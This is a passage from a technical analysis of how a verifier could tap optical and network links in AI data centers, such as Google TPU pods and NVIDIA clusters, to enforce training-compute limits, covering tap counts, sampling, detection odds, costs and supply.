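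The last row gives the number of taps needed however the OCSes are configured. One half of the pod has 32 cubes with 96 cables each, or 3,072 cables, and the OCSes could connect all of them to the other half. The verifier therefore has to tap all 3,072, six times as many as for the fixed 16 × 16 × 16 torus.

A verifier can't assume the operator will use only simple shapes, either. On one day in November 2022, 28% of the jobs in Google's sample ran on "twisted" tori, which use the same cables with some of the circuits rearranged. In *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale*, Green, Yuki and Thottethodi (2026) used an optimization program to design irregular ways to connect the same cubes. In simulations, these moved data 1.6 times as fast as the best torus when every chip sent data to every other.

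In the TPU v4, a training job keeps one arrangement of circuits from start to finish. Faults can also prompt circuit changes, and Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* lists OCS reconfiguration among the reliability features of the current training chip.

### Using opposite faces to separate every cube

If every circuit joins a "+" cable to a "−" cable, the verifier can cover every circuit between cubes by placing the same 3,072 taps on all the "+" cables. This shrinks the unobserved group from 2,048 chips to 64.

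The published evidence suggests that each circuit joins a "+" cable to a "−" cable. Liu and colleagues write that each of the pod's 6,144 ports has 64 possible partners. That matches the number of "−" cables a "+" cable could reach, one from each of the 64 cubes, including its own. An OCS receives 128 cables, so a port that could join any other would have 127 possible partners.

No smaller set of taps would still work after reconfiguration, unless the permitted group is larger than half the pod. At each OCS, the verifier can skip tapping either all 64 cables of one sign or both cables from every cube in a single permitted group. The second option skips more cables only when the group has more than 32 cubes, or 2,048 chips. For example, if the agreement allowed 48 cubes to work together, the verifier could tap just the 1,536 cables from the other 16 cubes.

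An inspector should check whether the rule about faces comes from the hardware or only from the way Google uses it. Each TPU v4 cable contains two fibers, so the pod has 12,288 fibers, and the 3,072 "+" cables contain 6,144 of them. According to Liu and colleagues, the two fibers of a cable go to a north port and a south port on the OCS. The mirrors may therefore be able to join two "+" cables, even if Google's software never does so. Tapping the north fiber of every cable would avoid this problem. It also requires tapping 6,144 fibers and relies only on circuits running from north to south, but it means working on twice as many cables.

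Taps on the optical cables can't divide a cube into smaller parts, because the links inside it are copper cables and traces on circuit boards. In Google's one-day sample, 29% of jobs used fewer than 64 chips and could have run without any traffic crossing an optical cable.

The cubes can also reach each other through the data center network, since each of the 16 host computers in a TPU v4 rack connects to it. Liu and colleagues put the bandwidth within the pod at 50 to 100 times that of this network, but the slower route is adequate for low-communication training. A complete cut around one cube therefore includes its 96 optical cables and 16 host connections.

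### How newer pods change the requirement

A verifier enforcing a limit of 10²⁵ operations in 90 days might not need to tap the inside of a TPU v4 pod. *A Machine Learning Supercomputer With An Optically Reconfigurable Interconnect and Embeddings Support* (Jouppi and Swing, 2023) lists the chip's speed as 275 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilization, about 11,700 chips could reach the limit in 90 days, while a pod of 4,096 would need about 257 days.

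The current generation reverses this conclusion. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes the TPU 8t, a training chip that Google announced in April 2026. A TPU 8t pod has 9,600 chips in a 3D torus, and each chip can perform 12.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 4-bit numbers. If the speed halves each time the number format doubles in length, each chip can perform about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. One pod at 40% utilization would then reach 10²⁵ operations in under ten days and 10²⁶ in about 96. The largest group that could not reach 10²⁵ operations in 90 days has about 1,000 chips, roughly a ninth of the pod, so the verifier has to put taps inside the pod.

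Cube layout has changed much less than chip speed. Green and colleagues at Purdue University treat every generation from the TPU v4 to the TPU 8t as having the same 64-chip cubes and the same restrictions on circuits. Slides from Google (2025) on Ironwood, the seventh generation, also list 96 optical links per rack, along with 80 copper cables and 64 circuit-board traces. The tap counts therefore grow in proportion to the number of cubes.

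| Pod | Cubes | Chips | Optical cables | Taps on "+" cables only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 64 | 4,096 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Ironwood | 144 | 9,216 | 13,824 | 6,912 |
| TPU 8t | 150 | 9,600 | 14,400 | 7,200 |

In each case, the verifier needs three taps for every four chips and leaves groups of 64 chips with no taps between them. One such group, a TPU 8t cube, would need almost four years to perform 10²⁵ operations at 40% utilization. Limiting groups to 64 chips in a non-blocking fat-tree would take nearly one tap per accelerator, but a tap in a TPU pod has to handle a faster and less standard link.

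The TPU 8i uses a different layout, which Google calls Boardfly. Eight boards with four chips each form a group of 32 chips joined by copper, and OCSes connect 36 groups into a pod. Each board uses 11 of its 16 external connections within the group, which appears to leave five optical links per board, or 40 per group and 1,440 per pod. Tapping all of these links would leave groups of 32 chips with no taps inside them. An 8i pod can have 1,024 active chips, which could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 112 days on the same assumptions as for the 8t, so a verifier shouldn't ignore such a pod just because Google sells the chip for inference.

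### Virgo: the network between pods

Google also introduced Virgo, a network for traffic between pods, in April 2026. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) describes it as non-blocking, with two layers of packet switches and several independent planes. It can connect 134,000 TPU 8t chips, about fourteen full pods, with a total bandwidth of 47 petabits per second between halves of the network.

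As in other multi-plane networks, the verifier needs a complete cut in every plane. Google hasn't said how many planes there are or how fast each link is, so the exact number of links is unknown. The links between the two layers must have a total capacity of at least 47 petabits per second in each direction, which means at least 59,000 links at 800 gigabits per second, or twice as many at 400.

Even taps on all of Virgo would miss a training run that fits in one pod, because traffic within a pod never enters Virgo. The taps would help enforce a limit so high that exceeding it required several pods, and they would copy the gradients those pods exchanged.

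The unobserved group could also be larger than a pod. If racks from two pods connect to the same lower-layer switch, the pods can exchange data through that switch without using the upper layer. An inspector should find out which racks share a switch. If any switch serves more than one pod, the verifier has to tap the links between the racks and that switch instead.

Pods can communicate through Jupiter as well as Virgo, so a cut around a pod has to include its connections to both networks. The racks connect to Jupiter to reach storage and general-purpose computers. Google also uses Jupiter to link sites for very large training runs, and Gupta and Mugazambi say that one training cluster can have more than a million chips, over seven times Virgo's limit. In the earlier example, exchanging gradients for the 671-billion-parameter model needed only three 400-gigabit links, so Jupiter would be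 adequate for ordinary training as well as low-communication training.

### Two-way light and optical loss

The fixed fibers are the right place for the taps, but they are harder to tap than ordinary data center links because Google sends light both ways through the same fiber. Sending light both ways halves the number of fibers and OCS ports that Google needs. At each end, a small three-port device called a circulator separates the two directions. Light from the transmitter enters the first port and leaves through the second into the fiber, while light arriving from the fiber enters the second port and leaves through the third to the receiver.

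A splitter with two ports on each side can copy the signals in both directions, because it diverts light from each direction to a different output. The verifier then needs a receiver on each output. The splitter must also reflect very little light. On an ordinary link, reflected light travels back toward the transmitter and does little harm, but here it mixes with the signal coming the other way. Google requires its OCSes to reflect less than about one part in 6,300 (−38 decibels), and a splitter in the same path would have to meet a similar standard.

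In Google's first version, the circulators sat in a separate box at the top of the rack. A verifier could tap these links between the transceiver and the box, where each direction still has its own fiber. Later versions put the circulator inside the transceiver, so the fiber that comes out carries both directions.

Both the optical switch and the splitter weaken the light. Urata and colleagues give a worst-case loss of 2 decibels for the Palomar switch, which leaves 63% of the original power. The table assumes a splitter between a block and the OCS and combines its loss with Palomar's. It ignores losses from fibers, connectors and circulators.

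| Splitter (live link / tap) | Light that reaches the far end | Tap's share of outgoing light | Tap's share of incoming light |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | – | – |
| 90 / 10 | 57% | 10% | 6% |
| 70 / 30 | 44% | 30% | 19% |
| 50 / 50 | 32% | 50% | 32% |

Outgoing light reaches the tap before crossing the mirrors and incoming light reaches it after, so the tap gets a weaker copy of the incoming signal. A 90/10 splitter barely affects the live link but may leave the verifier with too little light to read without an amplifier. Cankaya lists the need for amplification after the split among the main open questions about optical taps. Tapping only one end of each circuit, as the north-side method does, at least keeps any signal from passing through two splitters.

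Google's links may tolerate some extra loss of light. Liu and colleagues report error rates on working TPU v4 links about a hundred times below the level that error correction can handle. But an error rate doesn't directly show how much light a link can lose, so the verifier and operator would have to measure that on real links, including the weakest ones. In Jupiter, Google has kept patch panels out of the path to reduce loss and reflections. The fibers run straight from the blocks to the OCSes, so adding a splitter means adding connectors, each of which loses a little light.

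A verifier who has enough light still has to decode the signal. The TPU v4's links use a proprietary error-correction code and transport protocol, and the transceivers combine four or eight wavelengths on one fiber. Cankaya notes that a fingerprint of the raw bit stream probably wouldn't be enough, because operators don't normally keep the packet headers and couldn't reproduce the stream later. The tap has to find where each payload begins and ends, which on TPU links would require Google to disclose its formats. The verifier could test the disclosed formats by running a job with known data and comparing the fingerprints.

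## Recording all or only some of the tapped links

A verifier can put splitters on every link of a cut and record only a few links at a time. A splitter copies light whether or not anyone uses the copy. A recorder has to receive that light, turn it into bits, and store or hash them, and it can handle only a limited number of links at once.

### Where full recording is possible

In the running example, the upward fibers between spine and core can carry 8,192 × 50 gigabytes per second, or about 410 terabytes per second. At full load, that is 35 exabytes (35 million terabytes) a day. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing everything from one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, depending on how close the tap is to the chips. They conclude that a verifier would need random sampling, immediate processing or both.

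Hashing greatly reduces what the verifier has to keep, but a hash is useful only if the operator can later produce exactly the data that was hashed. This is feasible at the edge of the building, where Cankaya and colleagues propose to hash all traffic, because the operator can afford to keep the originals. Cankaya thinks it is plausible for the storage network too, citing DeepSeek's published figures, in which storage traffic peaks at about 40 gigabytes per second but averages about 3. Several scalable units could share one bank of recorders, provided the operator didn't saturate all their storage links at once, and the taps would show if it did.

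The compute network carries too much data for the operator to keep. The operator could try to regenerate the data by rerunning the job, but a copy that differs by even one bit has a different hash. Cankaya therefore proposes recording random samples of this traffic, and suggests that the taps could store the sampled data itself instead of its hash.

### One link at a time

In Cankaya's design, a splitter on every link at the chosen tier sends a copy of the signal to an optical selector. The selector is a small optical circuit switch, which he expects to cost $10,000 to $15,000. It connects one of 256 incoming links to the recorder and makes a new random choice at intervals. Because the switch selects a link while the signal is still light, the verifier doesn't need electronics to receive the other 255.

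A scalable unit in the running example has 256 leaf uplinks, so one selector can serve one unit and the cluster needs 32. With taps between spine and core, each pod needs four selectors, so the cluster again needs 32. The selector would have to switch together all the fibers that carry one direction of a link, which Cankaya lists among the unresolved parts of the design.

The selector passes one link in 256, or about 0.4%. Cankaya's recording budget is smaller, at 0.01% of the traffic, or about 20 gigabits per second for each group of 256 links. If the selector chose a new link every minute, a recorder with that budget could record everything on the link for about 1.5 seconds of that minute, or roughly one packet in 40 for the whole minute. Either would produce around 220 terabytes a day per selector at full load.

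The second method is better suited to gradients, which can travel in short bursts. At full speed, a pod's 1,024 uplinks could send the 1.34 terabytes of gradients from the 671-billion-parameter model in 26 milliseconds. If each ten-second training step had one such burst, a recorder that ran for 1.5 seconds would miss it about 85% of the time. A recorder that kept every fortieth packet for a minute would capture part of each of six bursts.

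### Why every link needs a splitter

Putting splitters on all 1,024 of a pod's uplinks and recording four at a time is a stronger check than putting splitters on only some of the links and recording those continuously. The operator decides which links the traffic uses, and the gradient exchange between two pods can fit on three links. If the verifier recorded 1,021 uplinks continuously and left three without splitters, it might never record any of that exchange. With 1,024 splitters and four recorders, it would eventually record every link.

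The verifier also can't hide where the splitters are, because the operator has to agree to their installation and each one removes a measurable share of the light.

Operators steer traffic for ordinary reasons, such as avoiding a faulty link. *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (Sohan, Spada and colleagues, 2026) describes the protocol that OpenAI and Microsoft use in their multi-plane clusters. In MRC, the operator's control software gives each network card a profile of the paths that a connection may use, and it can exclude particular paths. An operator could therefore steer traffic onto a link that has no splitter, so any such link in the cut is a gap, even if the operator's records show that it has carried almost nothing.

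### What routing puts on one link

The operator's routing also determines what the recorder gets from the link it is connected to. In the standard protocol for Ethernet AI clusters, each connection between two network cards follows a single path. The switch chooses an uplink by computing a hash from the addresses and port numbers in a packet's header. This hash is unrelated to the tap's fingerprints. All packets of a connection have the same addresses and port numbers, so they take the same uplink. A tap on that uplink copies the whole connection, and taps on the others copy none of it.

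Packet spraying chooses a path separately for each packet. *Load Balancing for AI Training Workloads* (2025) notes that many earlier designs did not seriously consider spraying because the packets arrive out of order. According to *PSP* (2026), network cards and switches now handle reordering better, which has largely removed that obstacle, and the industry is moving toward finer-grained load balancing. *Ofan* (McClure, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) lists spraying methods from Alibaba, NVIDIA, Broadcom, ByteDance and others.

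MRC is also a sprayed protocol. Each packet contains the memory address where its data belongs, so the receiving card can store packets in any order. Araujo and colleagues report that a connection typically starts with 128 to 256 paths and switches to a different one for each packet. OpenAI has deployed MRC on all of its largest supercomputers with NVIDIA GB200 chips, according to its *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026).

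Spraying helps the verifier because a recorder on any one uplink captures a small share of the packets from many connections. The number of connections depends on the wiring. In the running example, each GPU connects to the leaf switch for its rail, so spraying spreads its packets over that leaf's 32 uplinks. A job's traffic appears on all 256 uplinks of the unit only if the job uses all eight rails.

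Even when a switch sprays a connection's packets, they may all leave through the same uplink. McClure and colleagues analyze a switch that assigns packets to its uplinks in turn. Suppose 32 accelerators send at the same steady rate through a leaf with 32 uplinks. After one packet from each accelerator, the switch is back at the first uplink, so each accelerator's next packet leaves through the same uplink as its last, and this can continue for the whole transfer. They prove that the same thing can happen when the switch always chooses the uplink with the shortest queue. A tap on one uplink would then copy one accelerator's traffic and none from the other 31, just as with hashing.

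Their analysis also gives the verifier a reason to record the upward direction. In a fat-tree, a packet's path up determines its path down. Many spraying methods balance the upward links well but don't take the destination into account, so the load on the downward links can be much more uneven. In their simulations, the two methods above loaded the upward links almost perfectly evenly but badly overloaded some downward ones. A random sample of upward links is therefore more likely to be typical of the traffic than a random sample of downward links.

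Since the operator can change the routing, a verifier should plan for traffic that stays on one link and treat spraying as a bonus.

### How long detection takes

Cankaya gives the standard formula for the probability of at least one detection in n independent samples:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the probability that a single sample reveals the problem. For 95% confidence, n is approximately 3/p. If undeclared traffic uses k of a selector's 256 links at the same time,

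p = (k / 256) × a × r,

where a is the share of draws during which the links are active, and r is the probability that the verifier recognizes the traffic as undeclared after recording it. The table assumes one draw a minute and perfect recognition (r = 1).

| Undeclared traffic | Chance per draw | Draws for 95% | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One link, active 10% of the time | 1 in 2,560 | 7,668 | 5.3 days |
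| One link, always active | 1 in 256 | 766 | 12.8 hours |
| Three links, always active | 3 in 256 | 255 | 4.3 hours |
| One leaf's 32 uplinks, always active | 1 in 8 | 23 | 23 minutes |
| All 256 links, always active | 1 | 1 | First draw |

"Active 10% of the time" means active during one draw in ten. If the link were busy for six seconds of every minute and the recorder sampled sparsely throughout the minute, every draw of that link would contain some of the traffic, and detection would take 12.8 hours instead of 5.3 days.

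The number of draws matters more than their length, provided each is long enough to be useful. Drawing every ten seconds would cut the 12.8 hours to 2.1. The recorder needs time to lock on to each new signal, which limits how often the verifier can draw. Splitting the 256 links between two selectors, each with its own recorder, would halve the time.

Given these figures, sampling is a strong check on long training runs. Over 90 days, the chance of missing a link that is active 10% of the time is negligible. A link that is active continuously for one day has a 99.6% chance of being sampled, but the chance falls to 21% if it is active for only an hour. A 671-gigabyte model would cross one 400-gigabit link in about 13 seconds, and the recorder would have about a 0.4% chance of being on that link at the time. To detect a single such transfer, the verifier has to rely mainly on the storage and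 front-end taps, which can record everything.

### Keeping the draws unpredictable

The formula assumes that each draw is independent of earlier ones. A schedule that visited each of the 256 links once per round would be certain to record a continuously active link within the round, but an operator who knew which links had been recorded would also know that the verifier would not record them again until the next round. With independent draws, a given link has only a 63% chance of being recorded in 256 draws, but its chance on the next draw is always the same.

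Cankaya's tap designs let the operator inspect everything the taps send to the verifier, to confirm that it contains nothing confidential. If the recorder sent hashes while it was still on a link, the operator could tell which link the verifier was recording. Cankaya already recommends sending hashes in batches at fixed intervals, so that a rigged tap can't hide information in their timing. If the interval is longer than the time the recorder spends on each link, the batches reveal only the verifier's past choices.

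The order of the draws could also carry hidden information, since a rigged selector could choose links according to data it had copied. The verifier could address this by committing to a secret random seed in advance and revealing it after the draws, so that the operator could check that the selector had followed it.

### What a sample must match

A recorded packet proves only that certain bytes crossed a certain link at a certain time. It becomes evidence about the cluster's work when the verifier can compare it with the operator's declarations and a rerun of the declared job.

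Cankaya proposes that operators label each transfer with the job, data type, model layer and training step. Without a label, the verifier would have to search all the intermediate results of a rerun to find the few that the tap recorded. Under spraying, the recorder also has to keep packet headers, because the memory address in each MRC packet helps the verifier work out where a fragment belongs in the larger array.

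The label could be false, so the verifier still has to repeat the calculation. To check a sample of gradients, the verifier starts from a declared checkpoint, runs the declared data for that step and checks that the results match the sample. In a ring exchange, a packet may contain a running sum of gradients from several copies of the model, and the verifier then has to rerun the data for every copy in the sum. If the operator saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, the verifier may also have to repeat dozens of steps to reach the sampled step.

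Rounding makes results hard to reproduce exactly, because chips can get slightly different sums when they add the same numbers in a different order. Cankaya argues that the verifier can reproduce the results exactly if the operator records the chip model, the model's parameters, the way the work was divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size. Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment during inference. If the recorder has stored the data itself, the verifier could also accept a close match, within limits agreed by the two parties.

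In Cankaya's system overview, a simple trusted device makes the comparison. It gives the inputs to a faster, untrusted machine but withholds the result that the operator claims, so the faster machine can't fake a match by copying that result.

The compute needed for these reruns may limit detection more than the number of recorders does. If the verifier could identify undeclared work only by rerunning it, and could check only one sample in ten, r would be at most 0.1. Detecting a continuously active link would then take 5.3 days instead of 12.8 hours.

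Cankaya notes that the number of checks needed to rule out a given share of bad samples doesn't grow with the size of the cluster. For example, 300 clean checks give 95% confidence that the share is below about 1%. But a gradient exchange needs the same number of links in a larger cluster, so those links make up a smaller share of the total and ruling them out takes more checks. A single link is 1/256 of a scalable unit but 1/8,192 of the running example. Ruling out one continuously active link across all units with 95% confidence takes about 24,500 checks, or 766 for each of the 32 selectors.

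An empty recording can also be informative. An idle uplink is ordinary when the network assigns flows to uplinks by hashing, but if a declared training job sprays its packets evenly over all the uplinks, a link that stays idle through several training steps needs an explanation. The link may be idle because it has failed. OpenAI, for example, leaves unreliable links in service and lets the protocol avoid them. The verifier would therefore also need the operator's record of link faults.

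Baker and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to show from tapped data that a cluster ran only the declared code. One approach is to predict the traffic from the code, and another is to reconstruct the code from the traffic. A sample that matches a declared job confirms that the job ran, but evidence that no other jobs ran comes from a long series of samples that all match declared jobs.

Some samples will fail to match even when the operator is honest, because of a flipped bit or a fault in the verifier's software. With 32 selectors and one draw a minute, the verifier would collect 46,080 samples a day. If it checked them all and one in a thousand failed for such reasons, it would have about 46 false alarms a day. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to measure typical errors before relying on the system, and to agree in advance on a procedure that requires the operator to disclose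 progressively more until the parties can tell whether a mismatch was accidental or intentional. If the operator can't produce data that matches a fingerprint it was supposed to keep, he counts that as an outright failure.

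## Comparing the tiers by cost and access

A non-blocking cluster has the same number of links at every tier, so a verifier needs about as many splitters and selectors at the bottom of the network as at the top. The cost of tapping still differs widely between tiers, mostly because of the cables the operator has installed. Cankaya's estimates run from under 0.01% of a data center's cost for taps at the edge of the building to about 1.5% for taps low in the compute network. He would like verification hardware to cost less than 5% of the compute it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. His estimates cover only parts, not physical security, installation or the machines that check the evidence.

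### Copper and two kinds of fiber

A splitter works only on light, so copper links need a different kind of tap, and Cankaya considers two. The maker of a switch chip could add a circuit that copies some of the traffic inside the chip. This would add no delay but would require the maker's cooperation. The verifier could instead insert a retimer, a chip that cleans up an electrical signal partway along a cable. Current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds of delay each, and their makers would have to add an output for the copied traffic.

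Optical links use one of two kinds of fiber. Multimode fiber has a wide core and works with cheap lasers, but carries 400-gigabit signals for only about 100 meters. Single-mode fiber has a narrow core and reaches 500 meters or more, but its transceivers, the modules that turn electrical signals into light and back, cost 1.5 to 5 times as much.

Whether a splitter is practical depends on how much light the link can lose. For DR4, a common type of 400-gigabit single-mode link, the limit is 2.7 decibels with ordinary connectors. NVIDIA's reference cabling runs each link through two patch panels, and the four connections lose about 1.4 decibels in total. A splitter that sends 10% of the light to the recorder adds about 0.8 decibels of loss, leaving a margin of roughly half a decibel. An even split would add over 3 decibels, which exceeds the limit and would break the link.

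Cankaya considers 90/10 and 95/5 splitters feasible on single-mode links. On multimode links only a 95/5 splitter fits, and only if the cables bypass the patch panels. Even then the recorder would probably get too little light, and no suitable amplifier exists for the wavelength that multimode links use.

Single-mode links can tolerate less loss than the standard suggests. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centers showing that the amount of light reaching receivers varies widely, and he expects a loss of even half a decibel to cause noticeably more failures across a large fleet. A brief fault on one link can interrupt a whole training job, so the operator would prefer a 95/5 splitter.

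The recorder, however, needs enough light to read the signal. A DR4 transmitter typically sends 1 to 2 milliwatts into each fiber, so a 90/10 splitter gives the recorder 0.1 to 0.2 milliwatts and a 95/5 splitter gives it half that. A good receiver of the simplest type needs about 0.11 milliwatts, while avalanche photodiodes, which manufacturers already build into long-distance transceivers, need about 0.06. These figures leave out the light lost in the selector. If the selector lost as much as Google's Palomar switch does at worst, a 90/10 splitter would leave the recorder 0.06 to 0.13 milliwatts, so a verifier should probably plan on avalanche photodiodes. The next generation of links sends data twice as fast on each lane, and Cankaya expects taps on those links to need amplification at any split ratio.

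### Which links have which fiber

NVIDIA specifies multimode fiber for all networking components in its 127-server H100 design. The B200 version does the same, except for four single-mode links from the front-end network to the rest of the data center. For the B300 generation, NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* still lists multimode fiber for the servers. A verifier should therefore expect multimode fiber on the example's server–leaf, leaf–spine and storage links.

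Cankaya's cheapest estimate for the compute network assumes single-mode fiber between scalable units. That assumption is safer for spine–core links, which usually run farther, but it can't be checked against NVIDIA's 127-server design, which has no core tier. Scalable units in that design connect through leaf–spine links, which are multimode. An inspector would have to look at the transceivers to tell which fiber a cluster uses.

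The table gives the cost of parts as a share of the whole facility.

| Where the verifier puts taps | Likely medium | Is a passive splitter practical? | Traffic the taps copy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the building | Single-mode | Yes, though an active tap is better | Requests, answers, remote administration | Under 0.01% |
| Storage network | Multimode in NVIDIA's designs | After a change of transceivers | Training data, model loads, checkpoints | 0.3–0.5%, or 0.6–0.8% with new transceivers |
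| Above the spine switches | Single-mode | Yes | Gradients and KV caches that pass between pods | 0.2% |
| Leaf–spine | Multimode in NVIDIA's designs | After a change of transceivers | The same, plus traffic between leaf switches in a pod | 0.2%, or 1.5% with new transceivers |
| Server–leaf | Multimode or copper | After a change of transceivers; not on copper | All compute traffic between servers | 1.5% on multimode; no estimate for copper |

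The need to change transceivers may fade. NVIDIA's Spectrum-6 Ethernet switches have optics built into the switch package instead of removable transceivers. These optics can't be swapped for another type, but they use silicon photonics, which Cankaya lists among the single-mode technologies. Google's two-way TPU links are still harder to tap.

### The edge and the storage network

For the edge, Cankaya scales his estimate of 0.77 gigabits per second for 256 GPUs up to a site with 200,000, which gives about 600 gigabits per second, then multiplies by 100 in case real traffic is much heavier. Handling the resulting 60 terabits per second takes about 150 FPGAs (chips that engineers can configure for one task, here reading and hashing packets) at $5,000 each. Adding 300 transceivers at $450 each brings the total to $885,000. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that xAI's Colossus 1, a site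 of this size, cost $9.3 billion, so the parts would be 0.0095% of the facility's cost. The traffic estimate is rough, but even if it were ten times too low, the share would be only about 0.1%.

For the running example, the same arithmetic gives about $36,000 for the edge hardware in all 32 units. A failed active tap would cut off the machines behind it. Cankaya estimates that a 256-GPU unit earns $100,000 a day, nearly three times the price of that hardware, so buying duplicates of everything is easy to justify. The technology is already in use at Deutsche Börse, which runs the German stock exchange and captures trading traffic with dozens of FPGA devices. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version of their edge device in a few months.

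Storage taps cost more because the links are faster. Cankaya puts their cost at 0.3–0.5% of facility cost in his main text and 0.6–0.75% in an appendix. Adding up his components for one scalable unit, which he prices at $12 million, shows why the two ranges differ.

| Parts for one scalable unit | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six FPGAs | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| Receivers for 64 links | $20,000 | $30,000 |
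| Total if the links are single-mode | $35,000 (0.3%) | $60,000 (0.5%) |
| New single-mode transceivers | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Total with new transceivers | $75,000 (0.6%) | $100,000 (0.8%) |

The main text's range is right for a storage network that already has single-mode links. Cankaya's component costs add up to the appendix's range only if new transceivers are included, though he presents that range as the cost without them. NVIDIA's storage links are multimode, so the appendix's higher range applies to the running example.

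The number of FPGAs may also be too low. Cankaya expects the taps to handle about 3 terabits per second per unit, or 12% of the unit's storage link capacity. At the edge, he allows one FPGA for every 400 gigabits per second. Using that ratio here would require eight FPGAs and add $10,000 to $25,000 to the total.

### The compute network

Cankaya budgets $25,000 per scalable unit for taps between units, or about 0.2% of the unit's price. The selector accounts for $10,000 to $15,000 and an FPGA for $5,000. The rest covers amplification, splices and a margin.

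Cankaya correctly counts 256 links to tap, although he calculates the unit's traffic from 8 spine switches × 64 ports × 400 gigabits per second, or 204.8 terabits per second, and 8 × 64 is 512. The 256-GPU Supermicro unit that he prices comes with eight leaf switches and only four spines, whose 256 ports are just enough for the leaf uplinks, so Cankaya assumes that the operator adds spine switches to connect the unit to others. In a non-blocking network, half of each spine's ports face up, so eight spines have 256 upward links, which carry 204.8 terabits per second in both directions combined. The count of 256 matches NVIDIA's cable totals for the running example, so his figure of one selector is also correct.

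The count may understate the cost because it treats each link as one fiber. A DR4 link spreads its data over four fibers in each direction, so selecting a whole link would take four 256-input selectors working together. The three extra selectors would add $30,000 to $45,000 and bring the total to about 0.5% or 0.6%. Duplex transceivers would avoid this extra cost because they put all the lanes on one fiber as separate wavelengths.

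Lower in the network, the main expense is changing the transceivers. The 256 links have 512 ends, and each $585 module serves two, so new modules cost about $150,000. The taps add $25,000, bringing the total to $175,000, or 1.5% of the unit's price, which matches Cankaya's upper estimate. If the operator specifies single-mode optics when buying the cluster, Cankaya puts the extra cost at only about 0.1%.

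In theory, server–leaf taps cost the same as leaf–spine taps, but access is worse because half of the new transceivers go into the servers (all 1,024 of them in the running example), and many newer designs use copper for the lowest links. Cankaya regards leaf–spine as the lowest practical tier in most data centers. Splitters for leaf–spine links could go at the patch panels, where technicians can work without opening a switch.

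### Supply and the order of rollout

An agreement covering most of the world's accelerators would need many parts. Cankaya starts from an estimate of 15 million H100-equivalents, or 58,600 groups of 256, and multiplies by the parts each group needs. But his totals, including 390,600 selectors, correspond to 100 million accelerators, his figure for the 2027 stock. The number of links also depends on the number of chips, not their combined computing power, and one new chip can count as several H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, which is a better starting point.

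| Parts for storage and compute taps | 15 million accelerators | 20.2 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectors | 58,600 | 78,900 | 390,600 |
| Splitters | 19 million | 25 million | 125 million |
| FPGAs | 230,000–410,000 | 320,000–550,000 | 1.6–2.7 million |
| DR4 transceivers, if every link needs new ones | 38 million | 51 million | 250 million |

Splitters are unlikely to be in short supply, since China Mobile alone planned to buy about 200 million between 2025 and 2027. Selectors are scarcer. Manufacturers made about 10,000 optical circuit switches in 2023, and Cankaya uses a forecast of just over 50,000 a year by 2029. At that rate, 78,900 selectors would take more than a year and a half of the world's output. The comparison is rough, because a selector that picks one fiber out of 256 is simpler than the switches operators buy to connect hundreds of fibers to hundreds of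 others. Cankaya also thinks output has stayed small because of low demand rather than manufacturing limits.

Transceivers are the harder limit because AI companies want the same parts. TrendForce, in *AI Data Centers Ignite a Laser Shortage Wave* (2025), forecast that shipments of transceivers of 800 gigabits per second and faster would grow from 24 million in 2025 to nearly 63 million in 2026. The 51 million DR4 transceivers for 20.2 million accelerators would take up about 25 million double modules, or 40% of the shipments forecast for 2026. Replacing multimode with single-mode optics also adds to demand for lasers already in short supply. According to TrendForce, NVIDIA has reserved capacity at the main suppliers of one important type, and lead times stretch beyond 2027. The trade site LEDinside reports that suppliers are doubling monthly laser capacity to about 50.7 million units in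 2026.

Because of these limits, Cankaya proposes installing edge taps first. They would need only about 15,000 FPGAs and 30,000 transceivers to cover 20.2 million accelerators, even with his hundredfold allowance for traffic. Storage taps would follow within months if the need is urgent, and otherwise within about a year. Compute taps would come last, over several years, while manufacturers expand production of selectors and transceivers.

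This order suits a ban on particular models better than a limit on training, because the compute network, which carries the gradients, would get taps last. Until then, an agreement that limits training would need another measure. The operator could disconnect the scalable units from one another or switch off some of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's regime already requires the operator to power down hardware that the verifier can't check, and lets the verifier confirm that it stays off.

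The parties could also save money by requiring single-mode fiber in new clusters as soon as they sign, before any compute taps exist. Buying single-mode optics with a cluster costs about a tenth as much as converting to them later, and if the stock grows as fast as Cankaya expects, most of the accelerators in use in 2027 will be in clusters bought after he wrote.

### Choosing a tier for the 8,192 accelerators

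For the running example, one possible rule allows unobserved groups of up to 1,024 accelerators, and another allows groups of up to 256. The table shows the highest tier of the compute network where taps satisfy each rule, with the size of the largest group left unobserved in parentheses.

| Largest group the rule tolerates | Conventional wiring | Rails that meet at the spine | Rails that meet at the core |
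|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | Spine–core (1,024) | Spine–core (1,024) | Leaf–spine (256) |
| 256 | Leaf–spine (32) | Leaf–spine (256) | Leaf–spine (256) |

Under the looser rule, the right tier to tap depends on the wiring, because spine–core taps don't divide the cluster if the rails meet only at the core. Under the stricter rule, the verifier taps leaf–spine links with either wiring, but the margin for error differs. Conventional wiring leaves groups of 32, so several could merge by mistake without breaking the rule. Rail wiring leaves groups of exactly 256, so one untapped cable between two units would break the rule. If the rule allowed only 255, rail wiring would require tapping the server–leaf links.

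The verifier needs taps at the edge and on the storage network in every case. The next table totals the cost of the parts for all three places, assuming that a single-fiber selector is enough and that the cluster costs 32 × $12 million = $384 million.

| Compute links with taps | Fiber | Parts | Share of cluster cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spine–core | Single-mode between spine and core, multimode for storage | $3.2–4.0 million | 0.8–1.1% |
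| Leaf–spine | Multimode for both | $8.0–8.8 million | 2.1–2.3% |
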